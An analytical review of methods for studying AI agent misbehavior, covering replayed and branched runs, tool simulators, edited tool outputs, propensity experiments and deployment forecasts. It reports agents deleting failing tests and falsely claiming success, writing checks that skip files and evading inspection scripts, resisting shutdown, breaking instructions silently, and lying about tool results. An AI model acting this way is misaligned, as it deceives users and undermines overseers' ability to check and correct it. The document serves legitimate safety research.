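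The state needed to continue a run includes much that the agent never sees. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) save the internal state of each tool, the identity of the search index, counters and the state of the random number generators. A transcript contains almost none of this. A company that did not save snapshots during the run has to rebuild the state, usually by rerunning the recorded actions from the beginning.

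In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) use this second approach, which they call prefix branching. They wanted to know when an overseer should take a task away from a struggling agent. Their main tests used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. They re-executed each recorded run up to a chosen point and discarded the replay if any step differed from the original. From each remaining point, they ran every option: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting.

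In the ALFWorld branches, handing the task to an expert was the best option at 46% of the points where a trained predictor put the risk of failure above 0.7, and quitting was best at 48%. The original runs could not have revealed this difference. An ordinary log shows only what happened when the agent continued, so it cannot show whether an expert could have completed the task.

Zhang and colleagues normally executed each option once. To test whether that was enough, they repeated the branches five times at 72 points in each game. The best option changed at three points in ALFWorld (4.2%) and six in ScienceWorld (8.3%), and most of these were near ties. With so few points, the true rate for ScienceWorld could be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. One execution per option still seems adequate for training an overseer in these games.

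A single branch would not be adequate for the company because it would usually miss rare misbehavior. Coding agents also often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, as Bjarnason and colleagues found.

### Forking a software project

Software projects are among the easier environments to restore, because an isolated container can hold the files and run most of the tools. Li and colleagues used this to train a coding agent. After each run, they chose up to four steps where the model had been unsure, favoring those that change the project, such as file edits. They restored the project at each of these steps, sampled a different action, let the model finish, and ran tests that the agent had not seen.

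In one run, the agent had to fix a numerical precision bug. At step 3 it read the test file, found the relevant tolerance, and fixed the bug. In the branch from that step, it read the documentation instead, never found the right tolerance, and failed. The training method subtracted the branch's score of 0 from the original run's score of 1 and credited the difference to the decision to read the test file. Given equal training time on the same hardware, agents trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for agents trained only on the final result of each run.

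Restoring the files is not enough if the same commands can give different results. Li and colleagues ran the reference solution to every task three times, changing the random seeds and test order each time, and dropped any task whose results changed. This removed 6.8% of tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. They also froze a copy of every software package the tasks could download and recorded the web requests the tests made. If a later request didn't match a recorded one, they excluded the task.

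These exclusions make the branches more reliable but the sample less representative. An agent might be especially inclined to delete a test that sometimes fails for no clear reason, and the filter removes the tasks with such tests. A company studying test deletion may have to keep some unreliable tests and run more branches to average out the noise.

How the company scores each branch also matters. If it counted a branch as successful whenever the remaining tests passed, deleting the failing test would look like a good decision. Li and colleagues check which files the agent changed and count tampering with the tests as a failure. They report tampering on about 4% of all benchmark tasks, with or without the new training method.

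Forking also takes a lot of compute, accounting for 133 of the 321 GPU hours in each full training run. In a smaller experiment with a fixed budget, the benefit shrank when each fork used twice as much of the budget and disappeared when each used four times as much.

### Consequences and tendencies

A branch that starts with an action chosen for the model shows what follows from that action, but not how likely the model is to take it.

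Meng and colleagues make the first quantity precise. Their agents answer questions by searching for passages, reading them and checking claims. At a saved decision point, the researchers restore the tools, run the agent's actual choice in one branch and an alternative in another, and let the same frozen model μ finish both. Let Y be the final score, which is 1 if the answer and its supporting evidence are both correct and 0 otherwise. The value of action a after history h is

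Q(h, a) = E[Y | h, do(a), μ]

Here do(a) means that the experimenter has the action carried out, whatever the model would have chosen. The credit for an action is its value minus the average value of the alternatives:

Δ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − average of Q(h, a′) over the alternatives a′

An action's credit depends on which alternative it is compared with. Suppose the agent goes on to fix the bug in 60% of branches after editing the source, 5% after deleting the test, and 5% after emptying the test file. The deletion's credit is −0.55 compared with editing the source but zero compared with emptying the file, although the deletion is equally harmful in both comparisons.

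The model's own probability of choosing the action, π(a | h), appears nowhere in Q(h, a). To find out how often something happens after h, the company has to combine the two:

P(outcome | h) = Σ π(a | h) · P(outcome | h, do(a))

Suppose the model deletes the test in 8% of samples from h_12. After a deletion it falsely reports success 90% of the time, and after anything else 1% of the time. The overall rate of false reports from h_12 is 0.08 × 0.90 + 0.92 × 0.01, or about 8%. An engineer who started 100 branches with a deletion would see about 90 false reports. That count helps in judging how serious a deletion is, but it doesn't show that the agent misleads its users in 90% of runs.

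The way researchers choose alternatives can also make an action look more or less common than it is. Li and colleagues never let a branch repeat the original action. If a model edited the source 92% of the time and deleted the test the other 8%, every branch from a run that edited the source would begin with a deletion. Excluding the original action is sensible for comparing the two actions, but counting deletions in those branches would greatly overstate how often the model makes them.

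The value of an action also depends on the model that finishes the branch. Meng and colleagues show that if a new model's choices differ from the old model's by at most ε in total variation distance at each of the L remaining steps, the value of an action can change by up to 1 − (1 − ε)^L. With ε at 2% and 30 steps left, the value can change by up to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company that retrains its model may therefore need to run its branches again, even from the same saved state.

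### When the copy is imperfect

Meng and colleagues also bound the error that a faulty restoration can cause. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between how a branch unfolds in the restored environment and how it would have unfolded in the original one. Each branch's average score can be wrong by at most δ, so the difference between two branches can be wrong by at most 2δ. If the agent fixes the bug in 60% of branches after one action and 50% after another, and δ is 0.05, the true difference could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percentage points.

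This is a worst case, because a fault that affects both branches equally cancels out. But small faults add up over a long run. If each tool result has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 39% of branches with 50 tool calls contain at least one wrong result, and the bound is then too loose to be much use.

Meng and colleagues checked their setup by comparing restored states with the originals byte by byte, along with the next result each tool returned. They found no mismatches in 20,480 restorations on one set of questions and 19,456 on another, which rules out a mismatch rate above about 0.015% for either set. The audit covers only the parts of the state they listed, and their agent searched a fixed set of passages on a local server. A repository with background processes and login sessions would be much harder to restore. Liu and Lu's expired login token, for example, was discovered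 only when somebody deliberately tried to use it.

Li and colleagues tested imperfect replay by replacing some tool results in the branches with results from other reruns. The trained agent's success rate fell from 36.2% with no replacements to 35.6% with 5% of results replaced and 34.8% with 10% replaced. An agent trained without branches scored 33.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences are uncertain, but replacing up to 10% of results did not cause a large drop in success.

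Those errors were mostly random. Running more branches averages out random errors but not systematic ones. If the restored repository lacks a password that the original agent had, every package download fails in all 1,000 branches, and the company might conclude that the agent gives up easily.

### Why not use the live systems?

Many agents also use systems that nobody can copy into a container, such as a customer database, a team's chat service or another company's website. The simplest option would be to connect the branch to the real systems.

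*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, points out that giving the model live access defeats the purpose of testing it before release. The company wants to know whether the model would leak private data or damage a system, and with live access it could do either during the test. The Claude models that broke into real systems during hacking exercises show that this can happen. Branching increases the risk, since 100 branches from a point just before the model sends an email could send 100 emails.

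Live systems have also changed since the original run. A bug tracker that listed the bug as open may now list it as fixed, and an agent that reads this may sensibly stop work. The branch would then show how the agent responds to today's situation when its history describes an earlier one.

### OpenAI's tool simulator

The remaining option is a tool simulator, a language model that reads each tool call and predicts what the real tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues built one to test how a new model would behave as a coding agent inside OpenAI. They used about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees, sampled from runs where the company had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs and also served as the simulator, while GPT-5.5 generated the new continuations.

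A model that had only the tool call to work from would have to guess what the files contained. The researchers gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original transcript.** If the new model makes a call that the old one made, the simulator can return the same result, and it can adapt the result for a similar call. It can also reproduce temporary failures from the original run, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.
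- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a container with the right version of the repository, including files that version control did not track. It can run any command there that needs no network or outside service, and return the real output.
- **A database of past tool calls and results.** These come from other conversations and show what a given tool's output normally looks like.
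- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

The second aid makes this partly restoration. When the agent in the running example edits the source and runs the tests, the simulator can run them in the container and return the real test report. It has to invent a result only when the agent does something the container can't reproduce, such as asking a colleague a question.

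A simulator with read-only access to a real service can't save the agent's changes there. If the agent posts a comment on a bug report, the simulator can only return a false success message. When the agent reads the discussion again, the service returns it without the comment. The simulator has to store the comment and insert it into the discussion the agent sees, and do the same for every other simulated change.

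### How realistic were the simulated runs?

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator with a judge based on GPT-5.4. The judge received the shared prefix and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs. With all four, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers tested helped by itself, and the benefits appeared to add up.

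This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that simulated and real runs are equivalent. Let TV be the total variation distance between the real and simulated continuations. Given one of each, a judge can pick correctly in at most a share 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 of pairs, so its success rate sets a minimum for TV. The judge was right in 88.4% of pairs at first, which means that TV was at least 0.52. Its later rate of 50.5% means only that TV is at least 0.005, and TV could be far higher if the judge missed differences.

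This judge may have missed some of the simulator's errors. A judge that reads only the text cannot tell that a test report is wrong if it says 14 tests passed when 13 did. The simulator and the judge were also both based on GPT-5.4, so the judge may rate the simulator's typical output as plausible even when it is wrong. The two continuations came from different models, so a judge familiar with how each model typically behaves might have told them apart even if the tools had been perfect.

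The researchers also used agents to tune the prompts over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge more demanding. This makes the result more credible than if they had tuned only the simulator. But they tuned the simulator's prompt against only this judge, and the final score depends partly on when they stopped alternating. A stricter test would use a different judge and transcripts that were not used in the tuning.

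An average can also hide the runs that matter most. If 1% of simulated runs were obviously fake and the judge guessed on all the others, it would still mistake the simulated run for the real one in 49.5% of pairs. Those failures would probably not be spread evenly. Williams and colleagues note that the original transcript is less useful when the new model takes a very different path, and Gonuguntla's experiment showed that a run can leave the record almost immediately after a change of model. If a new model does something dangerous that the old one never did, the run is likely to be far from the record, where the simulator has the least information to use.

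For safety work, whether the agent behaves the same way matters more than whether the transcript looks real. Williams and colleagues also report some evidence about behavior. When GPT-5.4 continued its own old conversations with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use. This is a better test than the judge's, but a model that continues its own runs tends to stay closer to the record than a new model would.

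The company could check the simulator more directly on commands that it can run safely. After each of several hundred edits, it could have the simulator predict the test report without access to the container, then run the tests and count how often the predicted failures were right. This would measure errors that people could not see by reading the simulator's output, but only for tools that are safe to run, which need simulating least.

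## What can altered tool outputs and settings reveal?

A tool simulator is meant to return what the real tool would have returned. The company can also change a tool result on purpose to find out what the deletion depended on. The agent deleted the test right after seeing o_11, the test report with one failure. If editing that report changes the deletion rate, the model's choice depends on something the edit changed.

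### Editing the test report

The company copies h_12, changes one thing in o_11, and discards everything recorded after it. It then draws many new outputs from both the original and the edited history and compares the deletion rates.

The comparison also needs a third version as a control, with a neutral edit of similar length in the same place. One reason is that any new line might draw the model's attention to the tests, whatever the line is about. Another is that the company picked this history because the model deleted a test in it. Its exact wording may happen to favor deletion, so almost any change could lower the rate. If the model deletes the test in 8% of draws from the original, 5% with a line about reviews and 5% with a line about backups, then the line about reviews has no visible effect beyond that of a neutral edit.

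| Line added to the test report | Explanation it tests | Prediction if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| "A maintainer reviews every change to this branch" | The agent deletes tests when it expects nobody to notice | Fewer deletions |
| "The failure comes from a library this project cannot modify" | The agent deletes tests when it sees no way to fix the bug | More deletions |
| "The tests are part of the specification" | The agent thinks the user wouldn't mind | Fewer deletions |
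| "This repository is backed up every night" | None (control) | No change |

*Why do models task game?*, a study of agents that fake success, includes an experiment with almost exactly this design. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a web dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The automatic test that normally checks both requirements was off, and the model's instructions mentioned this. In one run the model met the time limit by spoiling the charts, noted that nothing would check the output, and marked the work as ready. It did this in 2 of 77 full runs.

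The researchers cut the run at step 111 of 133, shortly before the model committed to cheating, and added a notice to that step's tool result. The notice said that the test was back on and that the work now had to pass it. A control notice said the same test was still off. The first notice eliminated the cheating, while the control had at most a minor effect, so it was the prospect of failing the test that stopped the model, rather than the reminder of it. The researchers present this as proof that beliefs about checking can drive cheating, but they make no claim about how much cheating those beliefs explain.

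### How many draws are enough?

The dashboard effect was easy to see because the cheating disappeared. Suppose instead that the line about an unmodifiable library raises deletions from 8 in 100 draws to 15 in 100. The odds of a deletion, p/(1 − p), roughly double, from 0.087 to 0.176. That would be an important effect, but this experiment can't establish it, because the difference of 7 percentage points has a standard error of about 4.5 and a 95% interval from about −2 to 16 points. Even if the true rates were 8% and 15%, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

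The number of draws needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

where 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 8% and 15%, n is about 320, so the original, the edit and the control together need almost 1,000 draws. A fall from 8% to 4% changes the odds by a similar factor but needs about 550 draws per version, because there are fewer deletions to count.

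Real investigations often fall short of this. When the dashboard researchers repeatedly removed a sentence about the missing checks from the model's reasoning, cheating fell from 53 of 82 continuations to 40 of 77, a drop that chance could explain (p = 0.105). *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) introduces a system in which an AI investigator looks for odd behaviors and tries 5 to 15 prompt edits on each, with 30 responses per prompt. That is enough to find strong causes of common behaviors. But if a behavior occurs in 8% of responses, an edit would have to raise that to about 36% to have an 80% chance of being detected.

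### Removing one search result at a time

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) tested which passages in an agent's search results the agent needed by removing them one at a time. The agent, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It could search up to four times and saw up to ten passages each time. For each passage the agent had read, the researchers kept the recorded steps before that point, deleted the passage, and let the agent continue. They compared each new run with the original on the accuracy of the answer, the quality of the next search, and the number of turns.

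They also gave each passage and the question to a model with no other information, to see whether the passage improved its answer. Over 23,322 removals, this measure of usefulness had almost no relation to the effect of removing the passage (rank correlation of −0.026). In 35.7% of cases, removal hurt the run even though the passage hadn't helped the other model. The researchers call these passages bridge evidence.

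In one example, an agent had to find the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage naming Linda Lingle as the governor was useless by itself because it didn't mention her party, but the agent needed her name for its next search. A later passage about Lingle's party looked useful but made no difference, because the agent had already found her party in an earlier passage.

The 35.7% is less informative than it seems, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues explain. Only 3.3% of passages helped the other model, while removal hurt the run in 36.9% of cases. If these two effects were unrelated, bridge evidence would make up 96.7% of 36.9%, or 35.6%, which is almost exactly the observed share. The researchers therefore found no relation between the two. They also found none when they measured relevance with two search-ranking scores and kept only the 41% of cases where the scores agreed.

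A more important limitation is that the experiment has no neutral edit for comparison. On average, answers scored about 0.02 higher after a removal, on a scale from 0 to 1. We would expect something like this if many removals sent the agent down a different path that was better or worse by luck. Running the model at temperature 0 doesn't prevent this, because the input has changed. Such noise would push the correlation toward zero and cause some passages to count as bridge evidence by accident. Replacing passages with irrelevant ones, and running each version several times, would show how much of the effect came from the content of the original passages.

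Some separate evidence suggests that content matters. Names and topics that set relevant passages apart from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant passages. The company shouldn't edit only the tool results that look important. In the Lingle case, a file listing at step 3 might have influenced the deletion more than the test report did.

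### Varying twelve features at once

Editing one history in one place shows only how the model responds in that case. AISI's *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features across 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. The researchers built the scenarios for the study rather than taking them from transcripts. In one scenario, an AI picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. The study calls such acts "unsanctioned behavior" because they violate norms or human intentions but may have innocent explanations.

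Six of the features are "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. They are whether the AI has a stated goal, whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want, whether the AI is under threat, whether humans will review its actions, whether misbehaving would achieve anything, and whether its reasoning is private. The other six include instructions against misbehavior, encouragement to act independently, irrelevant filler text and the date.

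The researchers set every feature at random in each run, so they could separate the effects with a logistic regression:

log odds of unsanctioned behavior = b + c_1(F_1) + … + c_12(F_12)

Here b is the baseline for a given model and scenario, and c_i(F_i) is the effect of setting feature i to F_i. An effect of c multiplies the odds by exp(c).

To compare the two groups, the researchers measured how much better the regression fit the data when it included the strategic features (A), the other features (B), or all twelve (C). The strategic share is

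[A + (C − B)] / 2C

The strategic features' share is the average of what they contribute alone and what they add to the other features. It was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that a different choice of features might have produced a different split, so the roughly even split isn't a general fact about these models.

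A stated goal and a goal conflict each multiplied the odds of misbehavior by roughly 1.5, and when either had a large effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models weren't choosing actions mainly for their consequences, though the cues about consequences were reportedly often subtle. Human review also had a weak and inconsistent effect, unlike the dashboard notice, possibly because the notice named a specific test that would catch a specific fault.

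### Why compare versions instead of reporting a rate?

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer relative effects to absolute rates because a single rate has too many possible explanations. Suppose a new model rarely interferes with its own shutdown. It might care less about its survival than older models do, or it might be less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher can compare how often the model interferes when doing so would prevent its own shutdown and when it would not. The absolute rate also depends heavily on the scenario, because researchers can often construct one that pushes a model into a given behavior.

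They measure the change in odds because the same percentage-point increase can be a large or small relative change. A rise from 1% to 5% makes a behavior five times as common, while a rise from 50% to 54% makes it only slightly more common. The company still needs absolute rates to decide whether to use the agent, since doubling a rate of one in a million would matter much less than doubling a rate of 8%.

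### Tuning a scenario until the model misbehaves

In their first scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behavior, so they revised the scenarios until some appeared. Such revision is common in safety research, but it can lead to what they call circular analysis, in which the method used to find a behavior creates the apparent evidence about its cause.

Suppose the company suspects that an agent deletes tests when someone threatens to replace it. The company writes 20 versions of a scenario with such a threat and draws 40 outputs from each. The true deletion rate is 5% in every version, with or without the threat. By chance, the worst version will typically show about 5 deletions in 40, or 12.5%. The company picks that version, removes the threat and draws 40 more outputs. These contain 2 deletions on average, so removing the threat seems to have cut the rate by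 more than half.

New samples from the chosen version would correct this error, but a subtler one could remain. If the versions really differ, the company has picked the wording that works best with the threat, so almost any change, including removing the threat, could lower the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their revisions on random combinations of the features and on randomly chosen models, aiming to raise the average rate across combinations. They warn that their scenarios are still designed to produce misbehavior, so the effects may differ in ordinary use.

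A deliberate search can show that a failure is possible. Anthropic (2026) presents its simulations of agent failures from that summer as what its researchers found when they actively looked for misalignment.

### Clarifying the order to shut down

Experiments on shutdown resistance show how much models' behavior depends on the wording of instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the original study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models solved math problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, each model received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and went on to later problems in 88–95% of runs. With an added instruction to allow the shutdown, the rates were 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction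 took priority over "literally any other instruction."

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar experiment on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. They counted the model as compliant only if it immediately used the command that would shut it down.

| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
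| Shutdown takes priority, and the model should keep using the command | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No instruction about shutdown, which comes only after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear priorities explain the resistance in this setting and that the setting provides little evidence about a wish to survive.

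The evidence that instructions matter is strong, but the third version both changed the priorities and advised the model to keep using the command. The researchers added that advice because the model sometimes made no tool call at all, thinking this was how to accept the shutdown. They never tested the two changes separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise from 84% to 100%. The model's reasoning suggests that the priorities mattered, because whenever it failed to comply in the 84% version, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. In the first version, where the model complied in 7% of runs, saving its work first also counted as a failure, so the other 93% may not all have been sabotage.

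The threat to wipe the model tests self-preservation more directly, because it makes the consequences for the model worse without changing the order to comply. But compliance was already 100% without the threat, so the test might have missed a weak preference for survival. An effect would have been easier to detect if the threat had been added to the version with 84% compliance.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, notes that Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt. Most models then became more likely to resist. Unclear priorities can't easily explain this result either. The system prompt is supposed to rank higher, so if models resisted only because they didn't know which instruction took priority, the move should have reduced resistance.

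A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that a model might work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task and still obey a strong enough instruction, so compliance wouldn't show that this reasoning was absent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda agree that they haven't ruled out self-preservation. They distinguish between resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task and valuing survival in general, and argue that the first is enough to explain their results. The commenter considers the first worrying enough, because almost any task is easier for an agent that keeps running.

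### When a tool fails

A similar dispute followed the broken-tool experiment in *Is Gemini 3 scheming in the wild?*, which used a currency-conversion agent from an official Google tutorial. The agent's instructions prohibited it from doing arithmetic, but its calculation tool returned only a message that the work was complete, with no number. Gemini 3 broke this rule and calculated the amount itself in 16 of 20 runs. It did not warn the user in any of those runs that something had gone wrong.

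A commenter repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which broke the rule every time. With a clearer prompt, the violation rate fell to zero. The researchers replied that the ban on arithmetic was already clear, and that removing whatever triggers a violation doesn't show that the violation was an honest mistake.

The new prompt told the model to stop and report any tool that seemed not to work, and to put this ahead of finishing the conversion. A model that knowingly broke the old rule might still have followed this one, so it would be more informative to leave the instructions alone and edit the tool result. The original instructions told the agent to stop if a tool returned the status "error", so the researchers could make the tool return that status. If Gemini stopped, the vague message was probably the problem. If it did the arithmetic anyway, confusion about what counts as an error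 couldn't explain it.

### Edits the model doesn't believe

Test programs don't usually print review policies, so a model might take the line about reviews in the company's experiment for a trick. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an overview of how to investigate such incidents, describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after researchers had planted false, defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked deceptive, but Anthropic found that the model had interpreted the material as an attack and was trying to ignore it.

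An edit can also make the situation look more like a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a goal conflict increased the odds that a Claude 4.5 model said it was being tested, by up to a factor of two. Some of a goal conflict's effect on behavior could therefore come from the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

The company could put the review policy somewhere more natural, such as a contributor guide that the agent read at step 3. But the agent chose steps 4 to 11 without seeing that policy, and might have acted differently if it had. Resampling from step 4 avoids this problem, but the new runs may never reach a failing test. If the company continues the branches past step 12, the files must also match the edit. Otherwise, an agent told it can't modify a library may try anyway and find that it can.

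### From a cue to a motive

Suppose the line about reviews halves the deletion rate and the control has no effect. The agent might be avoiding detection. It might also infer from the policy that the team cares about its tests, or decide it can leave the failure to the reviewer.

In one scenario from Järviniemi and colleagues, a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it unless there was a goal conflict. The transcripts showed them often asking the user for clarification, which is a reasonable response to a tense situation, so the failures to send don't necessarily mean that the models were pursuing their own goals.

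The company can test which explanation is right with another edit, such as a notice that reviewers read only the source code, not the tests. An agent that was avoiding detection should go back to deleting tests, while one that had learned that the team values tests should not. *Why do models task game?* reports a similar comparison. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to set up a check that blocked code with type errors, in a project that already contained 258 of them. In 69 of 100 runs it didn't fix the errors, usually because it had written a check that skipped most files. Warning the model that the check would be inspected reduced this cheating, but it did so less when the inspector was a simple pattern-matching script than when it was a senior engineer. With the script, the model often chose a workaround that it guessed the script would miss. The model wouldn't show this pattern if the warning acted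 only as a general reminder to do good work.

The company could also vary whether an action looks dangerous independently of whether the agent is allowed to take it. *AgentBoundary* (2026) does this with four versions of each task. For test deletion, one version might attach an alarming warning to a test that the user has asked the agent to delete, and another might make a forbidden deletion look like routine cleanup. An agent that respects permissions should delete the test in the first version but not in the second, regardless of how dangerous the deletion looks.

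Testing one cause at a time can miss causes that matter only in combination. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson examined why Kimi K2.5, when asked to improve a funding email, often told investors about the company's surveillance work. Removing the ethically troubling details reduced the rate from 65% of runs to 35%. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several possible reasons together. Moving the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate once they had removed the stronger reasons.

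Changing the email's recipient also changed how often Kimi disclosed the work. Kimi disclosed it in 88% of runs when the email was for the board, but in only 23% when it was for a regulator and 11% for landlords. A model that cared only about stopping the surveillance should have been at least as willing to tell the regulator as the board. The recipient's financial stake seems to have mattered too, which a single edit to the ethical details would not have revealed.

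## Can old conversations forecast how a new model will misbehave?

Researchers who edit a scenario usually start from one where misbehavior seems likely. This helps them find out why a model deletes a test, but the company also needs to know how often a new model will delete tests in ordinary work. For that, it has to average the new model's behavior over the situations the company's developers bring to the agent. The old transcripts contain thousands of these situations, most of them uneventful.

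In a June 2026 paper, Williams and colleagues describe OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses old conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it. OpenAI can then check each forecast against the model's real conversations.

### From old prefixes to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
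2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count the responses it flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

In a chat, the new response is usually one message. For a coding agent, it is everything the agent does before it next replies to the user, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

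The company could forecast test deletions by sampling 10,000 prefixes at random from all of its old agent's work. The sample would include the prefix that led to the recorded deletion only by chance, which would avoid the bias of choosing a prefix because something went wrong after it.

Let D_Y be the distribution of prefixes in the old model Y's traffic, and A_c the set of responses that show misbehavior of kind c. The forecast for a candidate model X is

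r_c(X → Y) = average of π_X(A_c | h) over prefixes h drawn from D_Y

The real rate, r_c(X), is the same average over D_X, the prefixes that arise when people use X. The two rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between D_X and D_Y, but this bound is too loose to be much use for rare behavior. A distance of 0.01 would allow an error of 1,000 cases per 100,000 responses, and most of the behaviors OpenAI tracks occur in fewer than 100 per 100,000. Only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether old prefixes are good enough for forecasting.

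The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers removed identifying information and included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so the results apply only to the remaining conversations.

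For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The team also reconstructed forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were released.

### Large changes and small ones

The simplest forecast is whether a behavior will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a way to predict this using tests in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. These tests are built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. If a new model does worse on them than the old one, it might also misbehave more often in real use.

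Both methods made predictions for nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, which gives 27 cases. The table shows how often each method predicted the right direction.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Simulation did much better than the difficult prompts on the large changes, which matter most, but its lead there is less solid than 12 against 7 suggests. In five cases simulation was right and the prompts were wrong, and three of those concern extremist content. No model produced any such content on the difficult prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which counts as wrong. Simulation's correct predictions in those three cases rested on very few extremist responses. For GPT-5.1 it predicted a rise from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000,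 which would be about one response against two in a sample of 200,000.

The methods disagreed on direction in eight of the 27 cases. Simulation was right in six of those eight, a split that chance could easily produce.

Before a release, an evaluator can't know which rates will change by at least 1.5 times, and so can't tell which row of the table applies. A more useful measure is how often simulation was right when it predicted a change that large. Based on the published rates, it did so in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12.

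Small changes are hard to forecast partly because the behaviors are rare. A behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in 200,000, and one with a rate 1.5 times as high would appear about 30 times. That difference is 1.4 standard errors, so even a perfect simulation of this size would sometimes get the direction wrong.

### Is the forecast better than the old rate?

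Forecasting that nothing will change takes much less work than simulation. Williams and colleagues compared the two forecasts for all 20 behaviors in GPT-5.4. Simulation was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20, but it did no better overall.

The scoring rule was the negative log-likelihood. If a forecast gives a behavior the probability p, and graders then find it in K of N responses, the score is

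−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. The rule heavily penalizes a forecast that gave the observed count a very low probability, and errors on common behaviors usually add the most to the score. Three behaviors largely determined the result.

| Behavior (rates per 100,000 responses) | Old rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
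| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best at forecasting lying about tools. The rate of this behavior more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The loss from the method's poor forecast for fabricated facts was slightly larger than that gain, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the overall deficit.

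Simulation's forecast had a smaller error than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9, where the old rate was bound to be close.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across the three releases. Most of this correlation arises because some behaviors are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the old rates. The typical error was also similar, with half of the forecasts and about half of the old rates falling within roughly 1.5 times the real rate.

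Even so, OpenAI could not have predicted from the old rates that lying about tools was about to triple, because using those rates as a forecast means assuming that a new model will behave like the old one.

### How the preregistration changed

The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 predictions and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, so they could not adjust the predictions to fit the outcome.

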